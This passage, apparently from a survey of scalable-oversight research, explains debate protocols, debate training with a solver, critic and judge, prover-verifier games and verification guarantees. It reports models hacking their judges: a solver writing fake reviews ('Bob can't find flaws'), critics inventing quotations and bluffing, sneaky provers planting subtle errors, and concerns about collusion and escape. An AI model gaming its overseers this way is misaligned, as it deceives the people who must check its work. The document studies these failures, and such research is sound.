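Stability excludes many correct arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them true, and the conclusion needs every one. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is false without saying which, and so give each step a 99% probability of being true. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each step, so the prover can win very little by exposing it.

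For this argument, *ρ* is 100. Training needs roughly *ρ*^*d* debates before the rewards clearly favour the honest side, which here is about as much work as checking every step. Halving the argument in each of seven rounds doesn't help, because *ρ* is then 2 and training still needs roughly 2^7, or 128, debates. If the developers set *ρ* lower than the argument requires, the protocol may reject the argument even though it is sound.

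Brown-Cohen and Irving think this limits the protocol's usefulness but not its safety, since dishonest provers still gain nothing. Barnes, commenting on their summary, praised the mathematics but said it doesn't solve her original examples. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, so her problem had always been how to accept the sound ones.

She also sees some hope, because the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence, but the judge needs a reason to believe that the evidence is independent.

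*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and shows how much of this limit is unavoidable. The prover now states which subclaims are true. The opponent either wins the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure.

Suppose the prover claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support its conclusion, when a majority would be enough. If the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support don't support it, so checking one of them at random finds a false claim with probability at least 1/4. If the prover instead claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single false claim overturns the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the prover loses for making this second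 argument.

Over three levels with 99 papers each, checking everything would require 99³ (about 970,000) checks. A random path finds a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64, so a few hundred repeated debates would almost certainly find one. The new guarantee also applies to each question separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers needs at least about *ρ*^*d* queries. This supports Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that debate can verify only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive many errors. To do better, a protocol would have to exploit further structure in how people judge.

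### How little the judge has to read

The judge can have very little work to do if the opponent can find the error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

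They prove this using a form of cross-examination. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other names one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that step, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, this takes log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which is about 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The paper gives an example of around 20 queries for a million-bit input, though the exact number also depends on the length of the computation.

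In the 100-step argument, seven bits are enough to identify the false step. The proof assumes that the opponent knows which step that is, because its debaters have unlimited computing power and could factor the large number in the earlier example. It also assumes that the debaters know exactly how the judge reaches a verdict, which they would not know if the judge were a person or a language model. The result shows that reading time need not be the bottleneck in debate, but it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound holds for realistic debaters, and whether debates between actual language models follow it.

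### A test with small language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and questions from the *QuALITY* reading-comprehension collection. Larger models judged the final claims.

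Neither the prover nor the estimator learned reliably. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the story.

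Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn from training, and say that small scale doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't establish this, because they updated the prover only once every five iterations. A run of 100 iterations therefore included only about 20 updates, which barely changed the prover. They also list model size among the likely causes.

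They don't claim to have refuted the theory, and they did not test obfuscation. Their debates were shallow and contained no planted flaw for the estimator to handle. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original debate paper had lacked the power to detect obfuscated arguments, and that researchers need datasets built to provoke such arguments. Barnes would prefer to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and to test whether they reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether they beat a baseline.

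## Training models by debate

The 2018 proposal was a method of training, but few of the debates described so far changed the models that took part. Rewarding a model for winning reinforces whatever persuades the judge, including tricks that make the judge accept a wrong answer. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of being right.

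*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) describes an early training experiment using stories from the QuALITY dataset. The experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend, and half of these answers were wrong. Judges became more accurate, but the study could not show whether debate teaches a model to answer correctly, because the debaters did not choose their own answers.

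*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with competition mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the ratings that would otherwise come from people. Kenton also led the 2024 comparison of debate with a judge answering alone, which involved no training.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

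Each round of training works as follows:

1. The solver reasons in private and then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

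One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both roles under different instructions and learns from both. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems correctly on its own. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

The researchers had an answer key, but in the debate training they used it only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one solver on the judge's votes without a critic, and another on the answer key. The second solver shows roughly what the training could achieve with a perfect judge.

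| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Lower bound of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 0.7263 | 0.7174 |
| Judge who reads a critique | 0.7474 | 0.7369 |
| Answer key | 0.7730 | 0.7585 |

Replacing the judge with the answer key raises accuracy from 0.7263 to 0.7730, a gain of 0.0467. Adding a critic instead raises it to 0.7474, a gain of 0.0211. Debate therefore recovers about 45% of the accuracy the solver loses by learning from a weak judge.

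That percentage is much less certain than it looks because it is the ratio of two small differences. If the true accuracy with debate were at the lower bound in the table, the percentage would be only 23%. The answer-key result also comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

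The two-point gain matters less than what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. Finding the peaks in the table required an answer key, which a developer who needs the judge would not have. Such a developer cannot tell when to stop training and may easily go too far.

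Training by debate was also slower because the researchers quartered the learning rate to keep the two roles stable, and because only about half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions.

### How to tell that the judge is being fooled

A rising reward does not show by itself that a model is hacking its judge, since better solutions should earn more votes. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FP* the wrong ones it accepts, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects and *FN* the correct ones it rejects. Then

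MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. In the invented example below, the judge grades 100 solutions early in training and 100 late in training, and 70 solutions in each set are correct.

| Invented example | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
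|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Late | 69 | 24 | 1 | 6 | 75% | 0.33 |

The solver's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.93, although it solves no more problems than before. The judge now accepts nearly every solution, and because most solutions are correct, its accuracy drops by only nine points, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls by almost half. The MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can detect hacking by either player.

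In the run without a critic, the MCC fell while the solver got worse and its reward rose. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. The MCC could also fall because a solver improves, since its remaining mistakes may be subtler and an unchanged judge would miss more of them, but that does not explain the fall in the run without a critic, where the solver was getting worse.

### What the solver and the critic learned to write

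Without a critic, the solver learned to write the judge's verdict into its own solution, in comments written as if by the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem in the published transcripts concerns a boss who puts nine numbered letters on a pile in order, one at a time, while a secretary types whichever is on top. She has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the solver must count the possible orders in which she types the rest afterwards. The solver counted the 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of letters still waiting from letters 1 to 7 and assumed that she always types letter 9 first after lunch. But she may have typed letter 9 already, or the boss may bring it later in the afternoon.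 If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is 704.

After its count, the solver wrote imaginary reviews, one of which read "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." Bob is the critic's name in the instructions, but no critic took part in this run. The judge repeated the faulty count and accepted 128.

When the solver trained against a real critic, this behaviour did not appear late in training, though the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic often pointed out steps the solver had skipped or not justified. In one transcript, the solver had to minimise an expression and took the sum of three numbers to be about 3.62. The critic objected that at this value the cubic equation for the three numbers has only one real root, so they cannot all be real. The judge worked out that three real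 roots would have to be equal there, which would make the sum exactly 3, and rejected the solution.

The critic also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These objections sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. In another transcript, the critic claimed that a correct solution about logarithms was contradictory. The judge redid the algebra and dismissed the objection.

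The critic's original instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely conceded late in training, and critics with more combative instructions came to behave the same way. The critic's reward was 1 − *r*, so it received nothing for agreeing with a solution that the judge then accepted. Over many rounds, this reward affected its behavior more than the instructions did.

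### Why critiques had a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour long texts, and the critic also had the advantage of seeing the solution before writing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, correct and wrong solutions get the same reward, so the solver can't learn from it.

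The researchers therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits worked, but at 150 words the critic already used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game. They did not test a limit above 150 words.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players, which considerably qualifies the paper's title. Adding an opponent stopped the solver from hacking the judge, but the opponent then hacked the judge itself until the researchers intervened. A developer without an answer key could not have seen accuracy collapse, though an opponent that wins almost every round would be a warning sign.

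The 150-word limit also rules out a full explanation of some errors. This matters for the long arguments that Barnes and Christiano worried about, but competition problems with short solutions hardly test it.

### Invented quotations before a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic now relied mostly on bluffing, which easily swayed the judge. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and emphasised these claims with bold type and capital letters.

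The judge had the problem and the full solution, so it could have searched them for the quoted words. In the story debates, a small program checked quotations for judges who had no access to the text. The same program would probably have caught the invented quotations here, but not a false claim about what the solver had misunderstood.

The weakened judge's verdicts stayed more reliable when the solver could rebut the critique than with a critique alone, and were least reliable with neither. With the rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critique. In its rebuttals, the solver also learned to use capitals and accuse the critic. With the normal judge, adding a rebuttal brought no advantage.

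It is less clear whether hacking gets worse because the judge is weak or because it is weaker than the solver. Kenton's team stresses the gap between judge and solver. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, questions this using experiments with small models on school mathematics, without a critic. In one planned comparison, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge, and a 1.5-billion model against a 7-billion judge. The 3-billion judge was fooled 3.5 times sooner, even though it had the larger advantage over its solver.

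This suggests that the judge's own ability may matter more than its lead over the solver. Wang tested only 12 pairings of models, too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and the judge was at least as large as the solver in all but one. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge made simple mistakes, such as giving a reward of 0.82 to a solution that correctly reduced a problem to 5 + 8 + 28 but then gave the sum as 31 instead of 41.

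### The reasoning that nobody checked

Both players reasoned in private before they wrote. Neither the judge nor the opponent saw this reasoning, and the only rule about it was a penalty for getting its format wrong. The game therefore tests the arguments the players present but does not show how they arrived at them.

In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to deceive the judge by solving each problem correctly in private, choosing an error that would change the answer, and presenting the faulty solution as sincere. Anyone who read the private notes could have seen the plan, but the critic and the judge saw only the finished solution, in which they could at best find a mathematical error.

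At first, the solver was bad at deceiving the judge. It sometimes jumped to answers that its own working did not support, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. Training then made it abandon the instruction to give wrong answers, and its peak accuracy came close to that of a solver with normal instructions. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. An aim acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove than an instruction.

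In all these experiments, the judge could check the players' statements against the problem and its own calculations. An answer key settles whether the final answer is right, so the accuracy results do not depend on whether the arguments are valid or describe the models' actual computation. Because a solver can reach the right number through faulty steps, the judge may still have to solve the problem after the critic finds a faulty step to learn whether the final answer is correct.

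### Does the critic need training too?

Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than training without one, and infer that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result in 2026 without changing any model's weights.

They used best-of-*n* selection, the method behind Khan's persuasive debaters, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. They calculated how often each of *N* solutions to a problem would be selected if they repeatedly drew *n* at random and kept the one the judge scored highest. The solution ranked *k*th from the bottom has probability (*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ of being selected. With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the highest-scoring solution has an 18% chance, compared with 2% in a single random draw. Increasing *n* simulates stronger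 training.

The same selection can also apply to critiques. A model writes 50 critiques of each solution, and the calculation favours those that lower the judge's score most. It then favours the solutions that score best after these critiques. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, this takes about 52,500 model calls and costs around $500 per question.

When Arcadia Alignment selected solutions to programming problems only for the judge's approval, the solutions won more often but were correct less often. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the loss in accuracy. Selecting the most effective critiques brought no detectable further gain, either on these problems or on the logic puzzles and formal proofs that Arcadia also tried.

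The main tests covered only 28 questions, so they could have missed a modest benefit. The critics also had no private reasoning. They often claimed and retracted several flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt them. Results from selecting among such critiques may be weak evidence of what a trained critic could do.

A more basic difference may explain the disagreement. Best-of-*n* selection works on one question at a time and can only choose among answers the model already writes, whereas training can teach the model to use the same trick on every question, as it did with the imaginary reviews. After training on a fifth of the problems, Kenton's team concluded that learning to convince the judge transfers to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. A frozen critic may cope with the occasional persuasive error among 50 solutions but still fail against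 a solver that has had a long time to adapt to it. No experiment has yet compared the two methods on the same problems.

### Solutions that improve while the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, but with less reassuring results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious attacks, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version where the critic had the last word, the critic learned to approve the solution at first and condemn it once the solver could no longer reply.

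Kenton's team suspects that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, and Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to leave room for improvement. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it has more to gain from inventing them. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models, judges and rules, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

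A solver can learn from a judge that is getting worse because it learns from the difference between its rewards for correct and wrong solutions. Suppose the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but the solver's average reward is still four times as high for a correct solution as for a wrong one.

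*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures this difference with the agent score difference, log *p*₁ − log *p*₀. Here *p*₁ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*₀ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after a model has argued for that instead. If *p*₁ is 0.8 and *p*₀ is 0.6, the agent score difference is about 0.29.

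The two probabilities come from separate exchanges, so they need not add up to 1. If a judge believes every model, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are both 1 and the score is zero. That judge would still be right more than 90% of the time if the models were usually honest, so Sudhir and colleagues think judge accuracy is the wrong measure of whether an exchange rewards truth.

They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. For these results they used a variant based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(*p*₁ − *p*₀) and can range from −2 to 2.

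| What the judge had | Agent score difference | Average *p*₁ − *p*₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.235 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.229 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Debate gave truth the largest advantage, but it added little to what the judge achieved alone. Consultancy removed most of that advantage, perhaps because a judge who questions a single persuasive model is easy to manipulate. The experiment was small, and the models followed instructions to tell the truth or lie but had not been trained to win.

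Training can change the score, so a good initial value may not last. In the invented example used above to explain the MCC, the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.60. By the end of training it accepts 99% and 80%, a difference of 0.19, so the solver still gains from being right, but much less.

### What a safety case based on debate would assume

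A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's sketch, by Buhl and colleagues, outlines one based on debate. Any such case has to explain why a model that has learned to win debates would also be honest when people use it.

It would have to assume that training produces strong players. Kenton's team tested this by matching solvers and critics from different stages of training, and found that both had largely stopped improving after about 40% of the run. They had not reached the limit of their abilities, since the solver remained less accurate than one trained on the answer key. The critic was also better at classifying solutions than at helping the judge do so. It learned to classify them correctly when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict.

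For the case to hold, winning would also have to depend on the truth. The results support this for mathematics when critiques are short, but the runs without a word limit show how easily it can fail. Mathematical claims are unusually easy to check, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise on subjective questions.

Both players must also be trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting with models that do not collude and training them in a way that keeps them from colluding. In the experiments, the same model served as solver and critic, and the researchers did not test whether a model with a hidden aim would be lenient when criticizing its own solutions.

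The model would then have to stay honest after the game ends. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the critic, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, provided its attacks make the solver more truthful. But the same model plays both roles, and the experiments did not measure whether practice at inventing flaws makes it less honest elsewhere. The validation problems do not test this either, because they came from the same collection as the training problems.

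Finally, the remaining errors have to be acceptable for the intended use. The solver trained by debate still got about a quarter of the validation problems wrong at its peak. That may be acceptable if someone checks the answers later, but average accuracy is a poor measure of rare errors with severe consequences. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the questions on which an exchange gives truth the smallest advantage, since a single piece of vulnerable code could let a model copy itself out of its developer's control.

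## Training models to give solutions a weak verifier can check

In the debate training at Google DeepMind, the judge never changed, so a trick that fooled it kept working. Prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, train the judge as well. A large model called the prover writes solutions, and a small one called the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

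In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this game at OpenAI to make solutions easier for people to check. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier reads one solution at a time and nobody replies to the solution, so the format is closer to consultancy than to debate.

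### Solutions that nobody can follow

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems and models from the GPT-4 family. They first trained a prover only to reach the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and worked through each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right number.

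Paid raters then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that raters made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where a rater's check matters most.

### The training rounds

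The researchers split the problems into two halves, one for each model, and repeated the following steps:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. It sees equal numbers of both, written by the starting model and by the provers from all earlier rounds.
2. A fresh copy of the prover receives either helpful instructions or instructions to slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
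3. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem. Any that score no higher than the batch average get −1. A solution that scores above average gains the difference if it fits the role, and loses the difference if it doesn't.
4. Training stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions then go into the verifier's training data.

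In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The third step gives persuasion priority over correctness. For example, a helpful prover loses 0.8 for a wrong solution that the verifier scores 0.8 above average, but loses 1 for a correct solution that the verifier scores below average.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, and it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise which role had written a solution without checking whether it was correct. With the main reward, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but it did little better than chance in the last round.

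In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution adds up the areas of the rooms correctly, but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, or $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each.

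When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because a prover so similar to it can predict its mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures.

### What the raters could and could not catch

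The main human test had 75 raters, and Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments after excluding four raters who seemed to be guessing. Raters judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. The game therefore preserved legibility, which training for correctness alone reduces, but did not improve it.

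Raters became *less* accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This result is much weaker because it comes from a pilot with 10 raters, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have hidden some of the decline, and fatigue would have exaggerated it. If the result is real, the errors that get past a better verifier also get past people more often. The helpful and sneaky provers are one model under different instructions, so the training that teaches it to write legible solutions also teaches it to deceive skillfully.

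The game made solutions more legible, but OpenAI reports that it improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% with the game and 80% without it. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Raters could check a solution only against the problem and their own arithmetic, and they could do this whether or not the solution described how the prover found its answer. The method needs an answer key for training, and Kirchner and colleagues tried it on only one collection of easy problems.

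### A separate model to write the explanation

The legibility tax (the accuracy lost when solutions must be easy to check) may arise because the prover works out the answer in the same text that the verifier reads. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason without a legibility constraint and training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator that receives the problem and the solver's working and rewrites the working. A second, "sneaky" translator also receives the true answer and writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. A verifier learns from both translators' outputs. The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier started from a model with 1.5 billion.

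| Model | Correct on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same final answer as the solver 99.8% of the time. Its instructions contained the solver's answer and told it to end with that answer, so this figure mostly measures whether it could copy the answer.

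The low score for the ordinary game does not show how large the legibility tax is either. Kim and Lee changed several details of the original method and stopped after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Their prover also could not reason before writing its proof, which they name as another possible main cause of the loss.

They ran no tests with people. They observe that translations generally became shorter and more structured, but in one of their own samples the shorter proof is arguably harder to check than the long one. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The untrained translator is wordy but includes the sum 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the translator writes down 42 and 126 and then "Answer: 168", without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's text from the same round follows the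 same two steps but ends with 126, so a reader has to do the missing addition to know which answer is right.

The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator has to write up those answers too. During training, the translator's reward discouraged especially convincing write-ups of wrong answers, but outside training nobody can label the wrong answers for it. Kim and Lee report the verifier's average scores, but not how often it accepts a translated wrong answer.

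### Why a clear proof can hide how the model found the answer

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. That is a much weaker requirement than being faithful to the solver's computation.

A reader can check the proof 42 + 3 × 42 = 168 in seconds, just as they can check that 2047 = 23 × 89, but the check doesn't show whether the solver calculated the total or remembered it from its training data. The translator is instructed to keep the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. Two proofs that do equally well on both get the same reward, even if only one follows the solver's reasoning.

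Separating solving from translating can still help people study the solver. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training a model to make its working look good could teach it to hide its intentions. With a translator, developers can leave the solver's working alone and keep it for inspection, while users check the translation.

### When the checker can ignore the reasoning

For a reader to rely on the proof alone, her check has to be good enough. As in the conference schedule example, Zhang and colleagues require a known chance that the check exposes a false claim, whatever the model says. The claim must also be definitely true or false and stay fixed during the review. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes when the reviewer carries out the check correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that she does so. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most

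*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/*q̄* after each passed check. She rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it once the value reaches 1/*δ*. The probability that she ever accepts a false claim is then at most *δ*, even if the model adapts its lies to her questions.

For her to accept true claims, the model must also supply what she asks for with probability at least *a* each time. If she needs *K* checks, she accepts a true claim with probability at least (*ac*)^*K*. Each additional check protects her further against false claims but also makes her more likely to reject a true one.

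Whether this works in practice depends on the task. To check a claimed product of two matrices, a reviewer can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A false product passes this check at most half the time. In an example with assumed figures for human reliability, five checks let a false product through with probability at most 3.3%. Multiplying the matrices directly is an exact test, but the example assumes that the reviewer makes a mistake 6.2% of the time when doing so, which makes the upper limit on the chance of accepting a false product higher than with the five random checks.

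A conference schedule with 100 requirements is much harder. If one requirement fails and the organiser checks requirements at random, *q* is 0.99. With *c* = 0.9, *q̄* is 0.991, and limiting the risk to 5% takes 332 passed checks. The guarantee for a correct schedule is then at best 0.9^332, which is practically zero.

Zhang and colleagues would accept a model as the checker only if no strategy could fool it more often than some fixed limit. The trained verifiers in prover-verifier games do not meet this condition. Kirchner and colleagues tested theirs against a few kinds of attack, which does not establish a limit for strategies they did not try.

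Results were uneven in their simulations of free conversation between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 hard science questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of them. When Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet simply gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong ones without any revision and only 25% of the right ones. No experiment has yet measured *c* for people, so the human side of the guarantee remains an assumption.

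### Arguments made from pieces of the input

All of these games leave the model free to write any explanation that passes. Some researchers instead restrict a player to showing parts of the input, as in the 2018 pixel game. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses three players. Merlin sees a whole image and sends a piece of it to Arthur, who has to name the image's class from that piece alone. Morgana also sends pieces, but she tries to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur does not know who sent a piece and may answer "Don't know!".

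Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can agree on a code. Suppose pictures of boats and pictures of islands contain sea and sky equally often. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither patch is evidence of whether the picture shows a boat or an island. Morgana breaks the code by sending a patch of sky from a boat picture. Arthur then has to stop trusting such patches, and Merlin has to send something that distinguishes boats from islands.

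Wäldchen and colleagues derive a guarantee from this. If the best possible Arthur fails on a share *ε* of the images when facing the most damaging Morgana, then Merlin's pieces completely determine the class within some set that contains at least a share 1 − *ε* of the images.

The restriction to a subset matters, as an example with 14 images in two classes shows. Class A has six images with one fruit each, all different, and one image with six different fish. Class B has six images with one of those fish each, and one image with all six fruits. If Merlin sends a fruit for class A and a fish for class B, Arthur is right on the 12 single-object images and *ε* is 1/7. But an apple appears in exactly one image of each class, so over the whole collection it gives no information about the class. Wäldchen and colleagues call the cause of this problem "asymmetric feature correlation". It is hard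 to calculate for realistic data, and they tested their results on only two small datasets.

When the pieces are informative, the guarantee can be expressed in bits. If they indicate the right class with average probability *p* and the two classes are equally common, they carry an average of at least 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information about the class. For *p* = 0.95, this is 0.71 of the one bit needed to determine the class.

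Arthur's answer can't depend on anything outside the piece he receives, so the piece is a faithful account of which evidence he used. It doesn't explain how he got from that evidence to the class, and it explains even less about Merlin, who saw everything. Merlin may recognise a boat by its sail but send a piece of the hull, which is also good evidence, because Arthur finds hulls convincing.

The method also produces a new classifier rather than explaining an existing one. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) starts from an already trained classifier. Two agents debate its output, each arguing for a different class. Their arguments are the classifier's latent features, the numbers it computes from an image before choosing a class. When one agent presents a feature as supporting or attacking a class, the other adds it to its own arguments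 but may interpret it the opposite way.

Kori and colleagues illustrate this with a disagreement about a pizzeria. One agent objects that it puts pineapple on its pizza, and the other, who likes pineapple, takes this as a recommendation. The agents resolve the debate if they reach the same view of the claim. Kori and colleagues report that, in tests with two types of classifier on two datasets, these debates are more faithful to the classifier than conventional explanation methods.

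Agents that must use the classifier's own features cannot cite a feature it never computed. But the order of the arguments and the objections come from the agents, not the classifier. The agents also work through a surrogate, a second model trained to imitate the classifier. If the two models rely on different features in an image, the debate may explain the surrogate's decision rather than the classifier's. An auditor can test for this by removing the feature that settled the debate and running the original classifier again.

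## Tests of whether stated reasoning is the reasoning a model used

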